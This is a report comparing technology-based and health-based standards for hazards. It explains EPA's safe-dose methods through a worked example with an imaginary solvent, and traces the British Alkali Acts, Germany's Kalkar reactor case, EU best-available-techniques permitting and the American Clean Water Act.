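# Technology-based and health-based standards for new hazards, and what each requires a regulator to know

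## The two kinds of standard and the knowledge each needs

Governments control pollution, workplace poisons and other industrial hazards largely by setting standards, which tell a firm how much it may release or what protection it must provide. Most of these standards are either technology-based or health-based. A technology-based standard requires what available controls can achieve, whatever harm remains. A health-based standard sets the limit at the level a regulator judges safe for people, regardless of what controls exist. Some laws protect fish, crops or forests in the same way. The choice between the two kinds arises in laws ranging from nineteenth-century British controls on factory fumes to current rules for advanced artificial intelligence.

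American law contains both kinds of standard. Luken and Clark (1990), in *How Efficient Are EPA's Regulations?*, contrast two statutes that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) administers. Under the Clean Air Act, EPA set limits on common air pollutants to protect health, and existing factories had to install only the equipment needed to meet those limits. Under the Clean Water Act, EPA set uniform discharge limits based on the treatment that was available and affordable, and a factory had to meet them even if its river was already clean enough.

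The two kinds of standard treat cost differently. Technology-based laws usually refer to the "best available technology" (BAT) or a similar phrase, and most also require that an industry be able to meet the limit technically and without financial ruin. The Center for Progressive Reform, an American policy group that favours such standards, describes the regulator's job as finding out what an industry can achieve and afford, then choosing the most protective level within that range. Some laws also allow technology-forcing limits, which existing controls cannot meet, so that industry must develop better ones. Health-based standards often exclude cost altogether. According to Resources' *Health-Based Environmental Standards*, Congress all but explicitly barred EPA from weighing costs against benefits when setting such standards under several major statutes.

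Under a third approach, cost-benefit balancing, the regulator tightens a limit only until the next step would cost more than the harm it prevents. To do this, the regulator needs to know about both the harm and the controls, and to put a money value on illness and death.

### Basis, place and form

Whether a standard is technology-based or health-based depends on how the regulator arrived at the number, not on where the number applies. An ambient standard limits the condition of the air or water itself, while an emission or effluent limit restricts what one source may release into it. The best-known American laws pair health with ambient standards and technology with limits on sources, but other pairings exist. *The Regulation of Toxic Pollutants Under the Clean Water Act* (Houck, 1991) describes health-based limits on sources, which EPA derived for discharges of the pesticides endrin and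 toxaphene from tests on fish, with no duty to consider whether any treatment plant could meet them. Technology can also determine a limit on the air itself. *Environmental Protection Laws* (Ashford and Caldart, 2017) reports that the American limit for vinyl chloride in workplace air came down to 1 part per million because instruments could detect nothing lower, although regulators still recognised that level as unsafe.

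Ashford and Caldart distinguish design standards, which specify the device a firm must use, such as a catalytic converter, from performance standards, which specify only the result. Either form can be based on health, on technical or economic feasibility, or on a balance of costs and benefits. Regulators setting a technology-based standard usually choose a numerical limit rather than a machine. For nearly all types of paper mill, EPA worked out how far biological treatment could reduce suspended solids and oxygen-consuming waste, and made that level the legal discharge limit. Mills could meet the limit by other means.

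A regulator setting a health-based limit must still decide whether to protect the average person or the most sensitive one. For a technology-based limit, the regulator must decide whether to base it on what the industry as a whole can manage or on what each firm can.

### What a health-based limit requires

The first step is to identify the hazard, meaning what the substance does to people. EPA's *Reference Dose (RfD)* (1993) sets out the agency's method for harms other than cancer and genetic mutation. Assessors gather every toxic effect in the available studies and focus on the one that appears at the lowest doses, assuming that preventing it will prevent the rest. They give priority to evidence from humans, but most chemicals have little, so they rely on studies of rats, mice, rabbits or dogs. If no species is clearly the best guide to humans, they use the most sensitive one.

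The next step is to establish the dose-response relation, which is how the probability or severity of harm changes with the amount of exposure. For most kinds of poisoning, EPA assumes there is a threshold below which the body can tolerate exposure without harm, because many cells do the same job and a large number must die before an organ begins to fail. Assessors look for the highest tested dose at which animals show no significant increase in harm over an untreated group. Toxicologists call this the no-observed-adverse-effect level, and this report calls it the "no-effect dose". It depends on the experiment as well as the chemical. A study with few animals can easily miss an effect, and wide gaps between the tested doses can make the figure lower than it should be.

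Regulators often treat chemicals that cause cancer differently. EPA reasons that a few molecular events in a single cell can start uncontrolled growth, so any exposure carries some small probability of a tumour. A hazard with no known harmless exposure above zero is called a non-threshold hazard. The health-based approach is hard to apply to such a hazard because there is no safe level to find, so the regulator must either forbid the substance or decide how much risk people should bear.

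Third, the regulator needs to know who is exposed to the substance, by what route, in what amounts and for how long. EPA's method counts exposure from food, water and air together. Houck points out that an agency can estimate how much contaminated fish an average family eats, but that its estimate is less reliable for a coastal family and even less reliable for a subsistence fisherman.

The regulator then adds a margin of safety, the gap between the limit and the lowest level believed harmful, to allow for ignorance. EPA's standard practice is to divide the dose from a study by ten to extrapolate from animals to people, and by another ten for differences among people. Assessors divide by a further ten if the study was short, and by another if it found harm at every dose. EPA concedes that the original choice of factors "appears to have been rather arbitrary", though later analysis of data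 gave it some support. The agency considers the result uncertain by perhaps an order of magnitude, and warns against assuming that every dose below it is safe and every dose above it is dangerous.

All of this yields a safe dose or concentration, but an inspector cannot enforce it against a particular factory until someone has worked out how much each source contributes. For a river, according to Houck, officials must measure what the water already contains in all seasons and flows, and predict how a new discharge will mix, settle, break down and pass up the food chain. When the river exceeds its limit, they must find out who is responsible and divide the permitted load among the polluters. In 1990, after a two-year study and then a one-year study, Louisiana completed a month-long hearing on whether a single industry that supplied 95 per cent of the suspended solids entering Lake Pontchartrain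 had clouded the lake.

### An invented solvent, worked twice

Take an imaginary solvent, Q, and suppose that it damages the liver and has a threshold. In a lifetime study, rats that swallow 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight each day come to no harm. Dividing by 10 for the step from rats to people, and by 10 again for differences among people, gives a safe daily dose:

10 ÷ (10 × 10) = 0.1 mg per kg

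An adult weighing 70 kg can therefore take in 7 mg a day. If the regulator assumes that food accounts for 80 per cent of this, drinking water may supply 1.4 mg, so the limit for someone who drinks two litres a day is 0.7 mg per litre. A small river with a dry-weather flow of 100 million litres a day can carry 70 kg of Q a day within that limit, provided that the solvent mixes evenly, does not break down and has no other source. Three factories upstream must share the 70 kg.

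Suppose the study used too few rats and the true no-effect dose is 1 mg. The safe dose then falls to 0.01 mg per kg, the limit for water to 0.07 mg per litre, and the factories' share to 7 kg. Because every step multiplies or divides, a tenfold error in the no-effect dose produces a tenfold error in the factories' share.

A missing study can have the same effect as a wrong one. In EPA's worked example, a hypothetical chemical has a no-effect dose of 5 mg per kg in a 90-day rat study. Because the study was short, EPA divides that dose by 1,000 instead of 100. After a small adjustment for the large number of animals (a kind of adjustment the agency dropped in 2004), the reference dose is about 0.006 mg. Estimated human exposure is 0.01 mg, above the reference dose, so the regulator has to examine the case more closely. If a lifetime study had found the same no-effect dose, the reference dose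 would have been about 0.06 mg and the same exposure would have raised little concern.

Suppose instead that Q causes cancer without a threshold, and that people breathe it. The key figure is now the unit risk. EPA's *IRIS Glossary* defines this as an upper-bound estimate of the extra lifetime risk of cancer from continuously breathing air with 1 microgram of the substance per cubic metre, and gives 2 in a million as an illustration. Let Q have that value. A lifetime, in EPA's *Glossary of Terms* for its national assessment of toxic air pollutants, means 70 years. For a town whose air contains 5 micrograms per cubic metre:

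5 × 0.000002 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000

Of every million people who breathed that air all their lives, up to ten would develop cancer as a result. To turn this estimate of risk into a limit, the regulator divides an acceptable risk by the unit risk. No experiment on Q can determine what risk is acceptable. Minnesota's regulators use 1 in 100,000, according to the Minnesota Pollution Control Agency's *Cancer Inhalation Health Benchmark (IHB)*, and for Q that gives a limit of 5 micrograms. Houck puts the range in American practice at 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million, so the limit for Q could be anything from 50 micrograms down to 0.5.

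| Calculation for solvent Q | Limit | Tenfold change in one input | New limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold: no-effect dose of 10 mg per kg, factors of 10 and 10 | 0.1 mg per kg a day | True no-effect dose is 1 mg | 0.01 mg |
| Threshold: same figures | 0.1 mg per kg a day | Study was short, so a further factor of 10 | 0.01 mg |
| Non-threshold: unit risk of 2 in a million, acceptable risk of 1 in 100,000 | 5 µg per cubic metre | True unit risk is 20 in a million | 0.5 µg |
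| Non-threshold: same figures | 5 µg per cubic metre | Acceptable risk is 1 in a million | 0.5 µg |

The last two rows end at the same limit, although one corrects a scientific error and the other reflects a stricter view of what people should have to bear. An outsider who sees only the final limit cannot tell which change produced it. Houck thinks this invites abuse because political pressure can move a standard more easily when its basis is less objective.

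The choice between the two calculations can matter as much as any input, and scientists disagree about when each applies. McPartland and Edwards (2021), in *Finally—EPA takes steps to unify its approach to the evaluation of chemicals*, welcomed EPA's plan to try out a single method for cancer and other harms. For formaldehyde, EPA used a unit risk for cancer in its final evaluation of January 2025, but that December it proposed a threshold approach instead. In *Formaldehyde; Updated Draft Risk Calculation Memorandum* (2025), EPA argues that a level low enough to prevent sensory irritation will also prevent cancer. The draft also reduces the usual tenfold factor for differences among people, since irritation occurs where the gas touches the body and depends little on how each person absorbs or breaks it down. EPA could cite scientific advisers who had criticised the unit risk and favoured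 a threshold, and it kept its finding that formaldehyde poses an unreasonable risk. The Program on Reproductive Health and the Environment at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF PRHE) objected that the draft assumes zero cancer risk below a certain level and would severely underestimate the danger.

### What a technology-based limit requires

According to Wagner's *The Triumph of Technology-Based Standards*, EPA first determines what currently available technologies can do in an industry and then sets the technology-based standard. A regulator would not need any of Q's toxicity figures to set such a limit.

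To set a technology-based standard for a solvent, a regulator must survey which plants release it, from which processes and in what quantities. The regulator also needs measurements of how well existing controls perform, preferably at working plants and over a long enough period to show how consistent they are. It needs to know what the controls would cost the plants that lack them, and how many of those plants could afford them. It then has to group similar plants, because a limit that one process can meet may be unachievable for another. EPA used 25 subcategories for the paper industry. Within each group, the regulator sets the limit from the results of well-run plants or, in one American programme since 1990, calculates it from the results of the best performers.

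Houck considers technology standards the most effective means the United States has found against toxic water pollution, but he calls their development "the most Herculean task ever imposed on an environmental agency". EPA had to learn the engineering and economics of one industrial process after another, along with the alternatives to each, and then defend its conclusions against the industry's own experts. An engineer can gather such information by visiting a plant, sampling its outflow and asking to see the bills, whereas nobody can directly observe the lowest dose that harms a person over a lifetime. Esty (2004), in *Environmental Protection in the Information Age*, writes of statutes that "short circuit" the information a decision would otherwise need, and a technology-based standard is a clear example. The regulator still depends on firms for much of what it has to know, however, and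 Esty notes that firms guard some environmental knowledge for commercial advantage.

This shortcut can leave too much Q in the river or make the three factories remove more than the health-based calculation requires. If the best treatment in use at similar plants still lets through 30 kg of Q a day, the factories together release 90 kg, which is 20 kg more than that calculation allowed. The danger that remains after a firm installs the required controls is called residual risk. If the treatment lets through only 10 kg, the river receives 30 kg, and the factories have paid to remove 40 kg that they could have discharged under the health-based calculation. Economists have made this second outcome one of their main criticisms of technology-based standards. A regulator with only a survey of controls cannot tell which outcome it has produced. One that also has the toxicity study knows somewhat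 more, but if the no-effect dose is wrong by a factor of ten, the river's true capacity could be 7 kg or 700 kg.

### When a hazard is novel

This report calls a hazard novel when the evidence needed to set a health-based limit does not yet exist. Few researchers have studied it, so assessors account for the missing data with uncertainty factors of ten. If the only evidence is a short animal study that found harm at every dose, EPA's standard factors multiply to 10,000, and the limit depends more on the missing studies than on what is known about the chemical. There is also no record of exposure. Some EPA scientists are reassured when people have lived with a chemical for years without widespread illness, but they cannot have that reassurance about a substance that reached the market recently, especially if it causes a disease that takes decades to appear.

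Novel products also keep changing, and a toxicologist may finish testing one version after the manufacturer has moved on to the next. An American appeals court faced this problem in a 1970s case about polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), a family of industrial chemicals. Manufacturers had developed newer forms with less chlorine, on which EPA had very little test data. The court let the agency draw conclusions about the newer forms from evidence on the older ones, remarking that "scientific knowledge about the effects of chemicals cannot keep pace" with the laboratories that create them.

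Novelty also weakens the case for a technology-based limit, though the effect varies more. A filter that traps a whole family of solvents will probably trap a new member of that family, even before anyone has tested its toxicity in animals. But the regulator needs controls that someone has already used and measured. If no plant yet controls the substance, the regulator's survey will turn up nothing to copy. If the process changes every year, last year's measurements and groupings of plants may no longer describe the industry.

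## Britain and Europe: from best practicable means to best available techniques

Britain adopted a technology-based standard for factory fumes in 1863, long before toxicologists had a method for calculating a safe level. The fumes came from alkali works, which used the Leblanc process to turn salt into soda for makers of textiles, soap and glass. The process gave off hydrochloric acid gas. As demand for soda grew, the acid caused extensive damage to vegetation, according to the Environment & Society Portal's *England passes first Alkali Acts*. The Alkali Act of 1863 required each works to condense at least 95 per cent of the gas instead of releasing it from tall chimneys.

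The chemist Robert Angus Smith enforced the Act with four sub-inspectors. People at the time did not agree that the gas was bad for their health. The Environmental Chemistry Group's *Robert Angus Smith and the pressure for wider and tighter pollution regulation* records that many promoted it as a protection against disease. Smith did not have to settle this question, because his inspectors needed to know only how much gas a works generated and how much escaped.

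The percentage did not limit the total amount of acid in the air. A works that generated 10 tonnes of gas could release half a tonne, and one that generated 40 tonnes could release two, however many people lived nearby. Inspectors also found the percentage difficult to assess. In 1874 Parliament therefore limited the escaping air to one-fifth of a grain of acid per cubic foot, or about 0.46 grams per cubic metre, according to the Environmental Chemistry Group's *150th anniversary of the establishment of the Alkali Inspectorate*. An inspector could check that figure by sampling the chimney gas, without working out how much acid the process had generated. However, a works can meet a concentration limit by diluting the gas with more air.

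The 1874 Act also required owners to use the "best practicable means" of preventing the discharge of noxious gases, a duty that could apply where Parliament had set no numerical limit. Inspectors decided case by case what a works could reasonably do. Morag-Levine (2024), in *Uniform and Locally Tailored Emissions Standards in American and European Air Pollution*, explains that their decisions could vary with geography, climate and population. Smith asked in 1872 why a manufacturer in "a desert part of the county" should face the same rule as one in a crowded street, and why anyone should insist on the formality when nobody was hurt. Inspectors therefore did consider harm, but they judged it from their impression of the neighbourhood and its complaints rather than from a measured dose.

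The inspectors seldom went to court. An article of the time, reprinted by HackerNoon as *Alkali manufactories*, counts 1,057 works under inspection and only two prosecutions in 1888. One firm paid £20 for failing to use the best practicable means, and the other paid £50 for letting too much gas escape. So few cases could mean that owners complied or that inspectors were lenient. *The Control of Alkali Pollution in St. Helens, 1862-1890* (Hawes, 1995) gives a better idea of the results in one Lancashire centre of soda production, where inspectors eventually limited hydrochloric acid gas but had great difficulty with other fumes. Works could wash out hydrochloric acid gas because it dissolves readily in water, but a duty to use the best practicable means can do little about a fume that nobody yet knows how to capture.

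### Three German clauses and the Kalkar reactor

Continental governments relied on permits. A French decree of 1810 gave chemical manufacturers substantial protection against neighbours who wanted their factories removed, and in exchange required them to install controls. The system spread to Germany, where the law came to require the *Stand der Technik*, or state of the art. The term refers to current best practice, so the requirement changes as practice changes, without any amendment to the law. EU law on advanced AI now refers to the state of the art in the same way.

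German law also contains a weaker and a stronger version of this clause. The Federal Constitutional Court compared all three in *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), a dispute over a fast breeder, a type of nuclear reactor that produces plutonium, at Kalkar in North Rhine-Westphalia. The authorities had granted a first construction permit in 1972, and a man who owned a farm within a mile of the site sued. The state's higher administrative court thought that parliament should have set more concrete criteria for such a dangerous technology, and referred the question to the Constitutional Court.

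The weakest clause refers to the generally accepted rules of technology. An official applying it only has to find out what most practising engineers think, but the law then lags behind the newest methods. A state-of-the-art standard avoids this lag, because a method can qualify before the profession has generally accepted it or confirmed it in practice. Officials and judges then find it harder to establish the facts, because they cannot simply defer to majority opinion.

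The Atomic Energy Act used the strongest clause, "the state of science and technology". Licence applicants had to take every precaution that was necessary given current scientific knowledge as well as technology. Read strictly, the clause requires the authority to refuse a licence if science shows that a precaution is necessary but engineers cannot yet provide it. This goes further than a technology-based standard, and a regulator applying it has to understand how accidents happen and what harm they do.

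The Constitutional Court agreed that parliament itself had to decide whether to allow nuclear power, because the decision affected citizens' basic rights so deeply. Parliament had done so in the Atomic Energy Act, and the court did not require it to write detailed safety rules as well. The judges doubted that anyone could write rigid rules, and reasoned that such rules would hold back both technical progress and safety, whereas an open clause gave "dynamic protection of fundamental rights". They admitted that an open clause passes the difficulty on to agencies and courts and makes the law less certain, but accepted this because the executive was better equipped than parliament to keep reassessing the risks and adjusting the precautions.

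The court treated residual risk similarly. The authorities could license a reactor even though nobody could completely rule out future damage, but the probability of an accident had to be as low as possible, and the worse the possible consequences, the lower it had to be. The judges named no figure and left the executive to determine what risk was acceptable. They also held that parliament might have to reconsider its decision if unforeseen developments called it into question. Kalkar was a prototype, so in their view parliament did not yet have to examine what large-scale use of breeder reactors would involve.

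### Uniform and locally tailored standards

Smith's question about the manufacturer in the desert shows the difference between two kinds of technology-based standard. Under what Morag-Levine calls a uniform standard, every plant in an industry must achieve what the best available controls can do, wherever it stands. Under a tailored standard, the requirement depends on local conditions. Her example is a fuel ethanol plant that emits vapours that contribute to smog. Scrubbers can remove most of these vapours. A uniform standard would require all ethanol plants to use such technology, while a tailored one would exempt plants where the air is still fairly clean. The Alkali Acts contained both kinds, since the 95 per cent rule applied to every alkali works and the best practicable means varied between works.

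Tailoring a limit to local conditions can spare a firm from paying for controls that would do little good, but it requires the regulator to know more than a uniform limit does. A uniform limit on the imaginary solvent Q would require only the survey of controls and their costs. To tailor the limit, the regulator would also need to know the river's flow, how much Q it already contains, and what concentration is harmless, an estimate that would carry all the uncertainty of the rat study. Victorian inspectors avoided such calculations by using their own judgement, but outsiders had little means of checking whether the inspectors had treated two works alike.

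Britain and Germany carried this disagreement into European law. British officials assumed that the environment could safely absorb pollution up to some critical load, and they wanted scientific proof of harm before regulating. Germany did not require such proof. In 1983, amid concern about acid rain, it imposed strict emission limits that would require power stations and other large plants to remove sulphur from their flue gases, and it pressed for similar rules across Europe. Britain questioned both the evidence on acid emissions and the cost of the equipment. In 1984 it secured a veto over Europe-wide emission limits and the addition of the words "not entailing excessive cost" to "best available technology". The European Commission's 1983 proposal for a law on large combustion plants did not pass until 1988. Italy, Spain and several other countries also had strong reservations, so Britain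 was not the only cause of the delay.

A broader directive in 1996 extended technology-based permits to many more industries, but let authorities take a plant's location and local conditions into account. Expert documents on the best techniques were only advisory. By 2004 the European Parliament was complaining of "remarkable variations" in how countries applied the law. The Industrial Emissions Directive of 2010 made the experts' conclusions binding and made local conditions grounds for exemption, in a clause Morag-Levine thinks was probably a concession to Britain. She traces the British position to the common law of nuisance, which relied on proof of harm and local control, though she regards this as only one influence among competing economic and political interests.

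### How the European Union sets best available techniques

The directive covers about 52,000 large installations, from refineries and steelworks to pig farms. Its definition of "best available techniques" covers a plant's equipment and how the plant is designed, run and maintained. A technique is "available" if it has been developed on a large enough scale for the industry to adopt it under economically and technically viable conditions, even if nobody in the country concerned uses it. The "best" techniques are the most effective at protecting the environment as a whole.

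The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 10 February 2012* (2012) sets out how experts identify best available techniques. A bureau in Seville, now called EU-BRITE, convenes a working group for each industry, with members from national governments, companies and environmental organisations. The group first agrees on the scope and the data it needs, and members then have about six months to supply the data. The bureau plots the emissions of reference plants alongside the techniques each plant uses. It drafts a reference document, gives the group two or three months to comment, and holds a final meeting. After a vote by member states, the European Commission adopts the document's conclusions as binding law.

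*Directive (EU) 2024/1785* (2024), which revised the 2010 law, lets officials see firms' confidential data if they sign a non-disclosure agreement, while other participants normally receive it in anonymous form. Costs are harder to find out than emissions. The European Commission's *Evaluation of the Industrial Emissions Directive (IED)* (2020) assessed costs and benefits in only two sectors, large combustion plants and iron and steel, because officials lacked data on the others, particularly on what the techniques cost. A regulator using this method may therefore know less about the techniques and their costs than the method assumes, even though it needs no toxicology.

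The conclusions usually give a range of emissions for each pollutant, because the same technique performs differently at different plants. The local authority then sets a limit in the plant's permit but does not prescribe a technique. The limit applies where the emissions leave the plant, and the authority disregards any earlier dilution, so an operator cannot comply by adding air. The 2020 evaluation found that authorities usually chose the laxest figure in the range, although in most cases even this was stricter than the old permit. For a range of 5 to 20 milligrams per cubic metre, they would typically set 20. The 2024 revision requires the strictest limit the plant can achieve, and the operator must assess whether the plant could meet the lowest figure in the range. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/1785* (2024) gives 1 July 2026 as the deadline for member states to put the revision into national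 law.

An authority may still allow emissions above the range if the plant's location, local conditions or technical characteristics would make the cost of meeting it disproportionate to the environmental benefits. The authority then has to estimate the benefits of cleaner air or water at that site, which requires much of the knowledge that a uniform standard does without. Under the revision, the Commission must produce a standard method for comparing the costs and benefits, which may include putting a money value on lives. Authorities must review each exemption at least every four years and may not grant one that could endanger compliance with an environmental quality standard, such as a limit on pollution in the surrounding air. If the best available techniques are not enough to meet a quality standard, the permit must contain additional measures. The EU thus applies the same technology-based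 requirement everywhere first, then uses ambient standards to limit some of the remaining harm.

Emissions to air from the regulated industries have fallen significantly. The Commission's evaluators were confident that the directive had contributed, though they found it hard to separate its effect from those of earlier laws and other EU policies. They had no EU-wide data on whether plants complied with their permits, and assumed that the plants did.

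### How long a reference document takes

The Commission's 2012 rules allow 24 to 29 months for a routine revision and up to 39 months for a new document, but revisions have taken much longer in practice. A chart by LAI (2011), a joint body of Germany's federal and state pollution authorities, shows that early revisions took from about five years to more than six. BDI, the federation of German industry, also gives five years as typical. The working group on ceramics first met in February 2021. EU-BRITE's *BREF News* (2026) reports that its final meeting was in February 2026, and the final draft followed in April. Plants have four years to comply once the Commission publishes its conclusions, so a ceramics factory may not have to meet them until 2030 or later.

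The 2024 revision limits the exchange of information for each document to four years and aims for every document to be reviewed every eight years. It also required the Commission to amend its procedural rules by 1 July 2026. Member states approved draft amendments on 13 July, but Europalov's *Industriutslippsdirektivet (IED)* (2026), a Norwegian page that tracks EU law, still listed them as a draft in October.

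The eight-year target looks hard to meet. In 2020 the bureau and its working groups were handling six to eight documents at once. If each document takes the full four years, the bureau and its groups can finish 12 to 16 in eight years, but EU-BRITE's *BAT reference documents* lists more than 30. The conclusions for steel and glass date from 2012, and the document on organic fine chemicals dates from 2006.

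## Water pollution: why the United States stopped regulating from stream quality

In 1972 the United States also chose to control water pollution with technology-based limits first and ambient standards second, after seven years of trying the reverse. Under the Water Quality Act of 1965, states set ambient standards for how clean a river should be, then tried to work out what each factory could discharge into it. Not all of these standards protected health, because a state could set a river aside for industry. But deriving each factory's limit from them required the same knowledge of harm, exposure and cause that a health-based limit requires.

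### Six steps from the river to the factory

In theory, regulating from stream quality avoided waste, because firms would pay only for the controls that a river's intended use required. Houck, a law professor who wanted Congress to set a timetable for ending toxic discharges, argues that at nearly every step officials needed more knowledge than scientists could provide.

A state first designated a use for each stretch of water, such as drinking supply, fishing, recreation or industry. States could not make this choice on scientific grounds, and they could compete for new factories by changing a river's designation to industrial use. Some industries openly wanted this. *TMDLs*, a history of stream standards (Houck 1997), quotes the chairman of the American Iron and Steel Institute, who suggested classifying streams in heavily industrial areas for industrial use, with criteria to match.

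The state then set criteria, the physical and chemical limits that would support the use. A criterion could be a number, such as five parts per million of dissolved oxygen, or a general ban on "unreasonable" harm to aquatic life. For any one pollutant, officials might have a handful of studies on tadpoles or on shellfish in moderately salty water. For a poison, they might have a few high-dose tests on laboratory species. They had to extrapolate from these to everything else, including the combined effects of several pollutants.

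Monitoring was the next problem, because flow, temperature and oxygen vary enormously in small streams, and readings in large waters depend on rain, wind and the position of the monitor. Monthly samples from Lake Pontchartrain in Louisiana showed extraordinary swings in toxic metals. A state could calculate averages and trends, but in 1991 Houck still thought that a network able to detect every breach as it happened was largely unachievable.

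To judge a proposed discharge, officials had to predict its effect on the river. They assumed an upstream flow, an upstream concentration and a "mixing zone", the area around the outfall where the waste may exceed the criteria while it dilutes. The models often disagreed with one another and with later measurements. States acting in good faith reached very different decisions on permits because they started from different assumptions. Around 1970, few states had any method of prediction.

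When a river fell below its criteria, the state had to prove who was responsible. This is easy for an oil slick with one possible source, but the Lake Pontchartrain inquiry took years even though it concerned a single industry. If several polluters were responsible, the state then had to divide the permitted load among them. Federal law had called for such allocations since 1965, yet Houck found it difficult to name even isolated cases in which one had cleaned up a river.

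### Muskie's case to the Senate

On 2 November 1971 Senator Edmund Muskie of Maine presented a bill to replace this system. In his speech, in the Congressional Record's *Federal Water Pollution Control Act Amendments of 1971* (1971), he reported the findings of two years of committee work. More than four years after the deadline for submitting standards for interstate waters, only 27 of the 54 states and other jurisdictions in the programme had fully approved ones. Only one enforcement case had reached the courts in more than two decades. That case, involving a Midwestern city, took over four years to settle. The city later built a sewage plant, but within two years the plant was treating only half the city's sewage. Congress's auditors had also examined state permit files on 80 industrial plants along 170 miles of the Mississippi and found the amount of waste recorded for only 52 of them.

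These figures show that the programme was failing, but ignorance of the effects of pollution was only part of the reason. The enforcement procedure dated from 1948 and was so cumbersome that it could explain the lack of court cases by itself. Discharge figures were missing because firms could withhold anything they considered a trade secret and federal officials had no right to enter a plant. The count of approved standards also needs careful reading, because Houck writes in his 1997 history that nearly all states had at least minimum standards approved by about 1970, but that the plans for turning those standards into cuts in pollution never appeared.

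Muskie told the Senate that if the law limited discharges directly, the EPA administrator could require the best control technology and "need not search for a precise link between pollution and water quality". He quoted a law professor, William Rodgers, who looked forward to an end to "useless two million dollar studies proving that sulfite waste liquor harms oysters". The senators who negotiated the final law wrote that stream standards often could not yield limits that would survive in court, because models of water quality were too imprecise. Senator Buckley of New York took the most cautious position, arguing that the law should presume new substances pollute water because people knew so little about what they would do in it.

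Other motives had nothing to do with information, and a member of Congress could share them while still believing that the models worked. Representative Harrington of Massachusetts wanted national limits to stop firms from "shopping" for states with lax rules, which he feared would put people out of work. The governor of Minnesota also supported uniform standards to prevent a race to the bottom. Representative Vanik of Ohio said that powerful economic interests kept states from setting meaningful standards. Muskie's committee also objected in principle to using any river, lake or ocean to treat waste, even if no one could show that the waste did harm.

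Muskie admitted that the government did not understand pollution controls very well either. An earlier federal guideline required every industry to achieve the equivalent of secondary treatment, the stage of sewage treatment that removes between 50 and 90 per cent of organic pollution. Six years after the 1965 Act, officials still did not know what that equivalent was for each industry, what the technical limits of control were, or what control would cost. Muskie said the administration's estimate of $94.5 billion for ending all discharges by 1981 had no basis in fact. The bill therefore included reporting duties, which he expected to give Congress enough knowledge by the mid-1970s to decide whether to change course. The new approach also depended on information the government lacked, but Congress believed it could resolve questions about treatment plants sooner than questions about rivers.

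### The case for keeping stream standards

Most states, a wide range of industries and senior administration officials opposed the change. Governor Nelson Rockefeller of New York told a House committee that he preferred classifying waters to setting "arbitrary emission standards", and that states knew local conditions best. Pennsylvania's environmental officials said they already used mathematical models to calculate how much treatment each watershed needed. Russell Train, who chaired the President's Council on Environmental Quality, said he would be "truly amazed" if a nation that had sent men to the moon could not learn within five years to predict how discharges affect water. The President's chief economic adviser, McCracken, argued that a national standard unrelated to how the water was used would waste scarce resources.

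McCracken's objection depends on Train's optimism being justified, because a wrong estimate of how much waste a river can absorb can cost more than the treatment it avoids. The objection is strongest where a single plant discharges a well-understood waste into a large body of water, and weakest for poisons, which few studies had examined.

Opponents of the law kept arguing for stream standards after it passed. The National Water Commission, whose members came from utilities, agribusiness and state water management, reported in 1973 that scientifically based models were available and improving rapidly, and urged Congress to return to stream standards. A second commission reviewed the law in 1976. Its only state representative, Ladd Davies of Arkansas, said he was "strongly opposed to treatment for treatment sake". Defenders of the law found this criticism weaker than he intended, because the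 law's stated goal was to end discharges altogether.

The opponents did keep stream standards in the law. The House had passed a bill that kept them as the main basis for regulation and postponed technology-based limits until after a further study. The Senate rejected the delay but agreed to keep the standards for waters that technology-based limits failed to clean up. Section 303(d) of the law requires states to list those waters, rank them by how polluted they are and calculate a "total maximum daily load" for each, meaning the most pollution it can receive and still meet its standard. The calculation must include a margin of safety. Another clause requires permits to include any stricter limit needed to meet a stream standard.

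The Senate expected little from this backstop, and Muskie told EPA to give section 303 "secondary priority". States and EPA largely ignored it until environmental groups began suing in the 1990s. Idaho's list of polluted waters then grew from 32 to 960. Houck attributes most of the pollution on the new lists to diffuse sources such as runoff, which the Act's permits hardly covered. The lists are therefore better evidence of the technology-based programme's limited reach than of how well it worked on factories.

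### Technology-based limits in two stages

The 1972 law, now called the Clean Water Act, banned any discharge from a pipe or other identifiable point without a permit. It also told EPA to set national limits for existing plants in two stages, which Reed (1982) describes in *Industry Effluent Limitations Program in Disarray as Congress Prepares for Debate*. By 1977 plants had to meet limits based on the "best practicable control technology currently available". For each group of similar plants, EPA averaged the results of exemplary plants of different ages, sizes and processes, then judged whether the reduction in pollution was worth the cost to the group as a whole. By 1983 plants had to meet stricter limits based on the "best available technology economically achievable", equivalent to the most advanced controls in use. New plants had their own standards. The Act also set goals of water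 fit for fish and swimmers by 1983 and no discharges at all by 1985, though Muskie had told the Senate that the 1985 goal was not enforceable.

A plant could obtain a different first-stage limit only if its processes, controls or costs were "fundamentally different" from those EPA had considered for its group. The Supreme Court held that a firm's inability to pay was not enough. The absence of harm was not enough either. When a state exempted a pulp company because its untreated waste had no measurable effect on the water, EPA vetoed the permit. A federal appeals court upheld the veto, reasoning that such exemptions would return the country to the ineffective system it had before 1972.

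Congress relaxed the second stage in 1977 for conventional pollutants, the non-toxic kind. EPA now had to judge whether the cost of further cuts was reasonable. It compared industry's costs with those of municipal sewage works, where it estimated that removing one more pound cost $1.15. Of the 41 industrial groups it screened, 22 passed the test completely and six in part. In 1981 an appeals court accepted the comparison but threw out the rules because EPA had omitted a second cost test that the statute required. Even this limited attention to whether controls were worth their cost slowed the agency considerably.

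In 1997 Houck wrote that industrial water pollution had "plummeted" and that cities were discharging less, although their sewage systems served more than twice as many people as before. Both technology-based limits and federal grants for sewage works contributed to the fall in municipal pollution.

### How toxic pollutants moved to technology-based limits

Congress had wanted stricter standards for toxic pollutants. Section 307 of the 1972 law required EPA to list them within 90 days, issue final standards within 180 days and make industry comply within a year. These health-based standards had to provide an "ample margin of safety" for any organism the pollutant might affect.

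EPA did not begin the list until environmental groups sued. It then proposed nine pollutants, leaving out many that Congress had named as urgent, and the groups sued again. When EPA took its proposed limits to formal hearings, it concluded that the science behind them was too weak to defend. It abandoned the limits, and a third lawsuit followed.

Weak science was only part of the difficulty. According to Houck, EPA also had more power than it knew how to use. The law appeared to forbid the agency from considering cost, so a limit might close a whole industry, which EPA found unthinkable. If it considered cost anyway, the result would be hard to distinguish from a technology-based limit. Setting the wrong number for a pollutant would have mattered less if the law had allowed EPA to soften the consequences.

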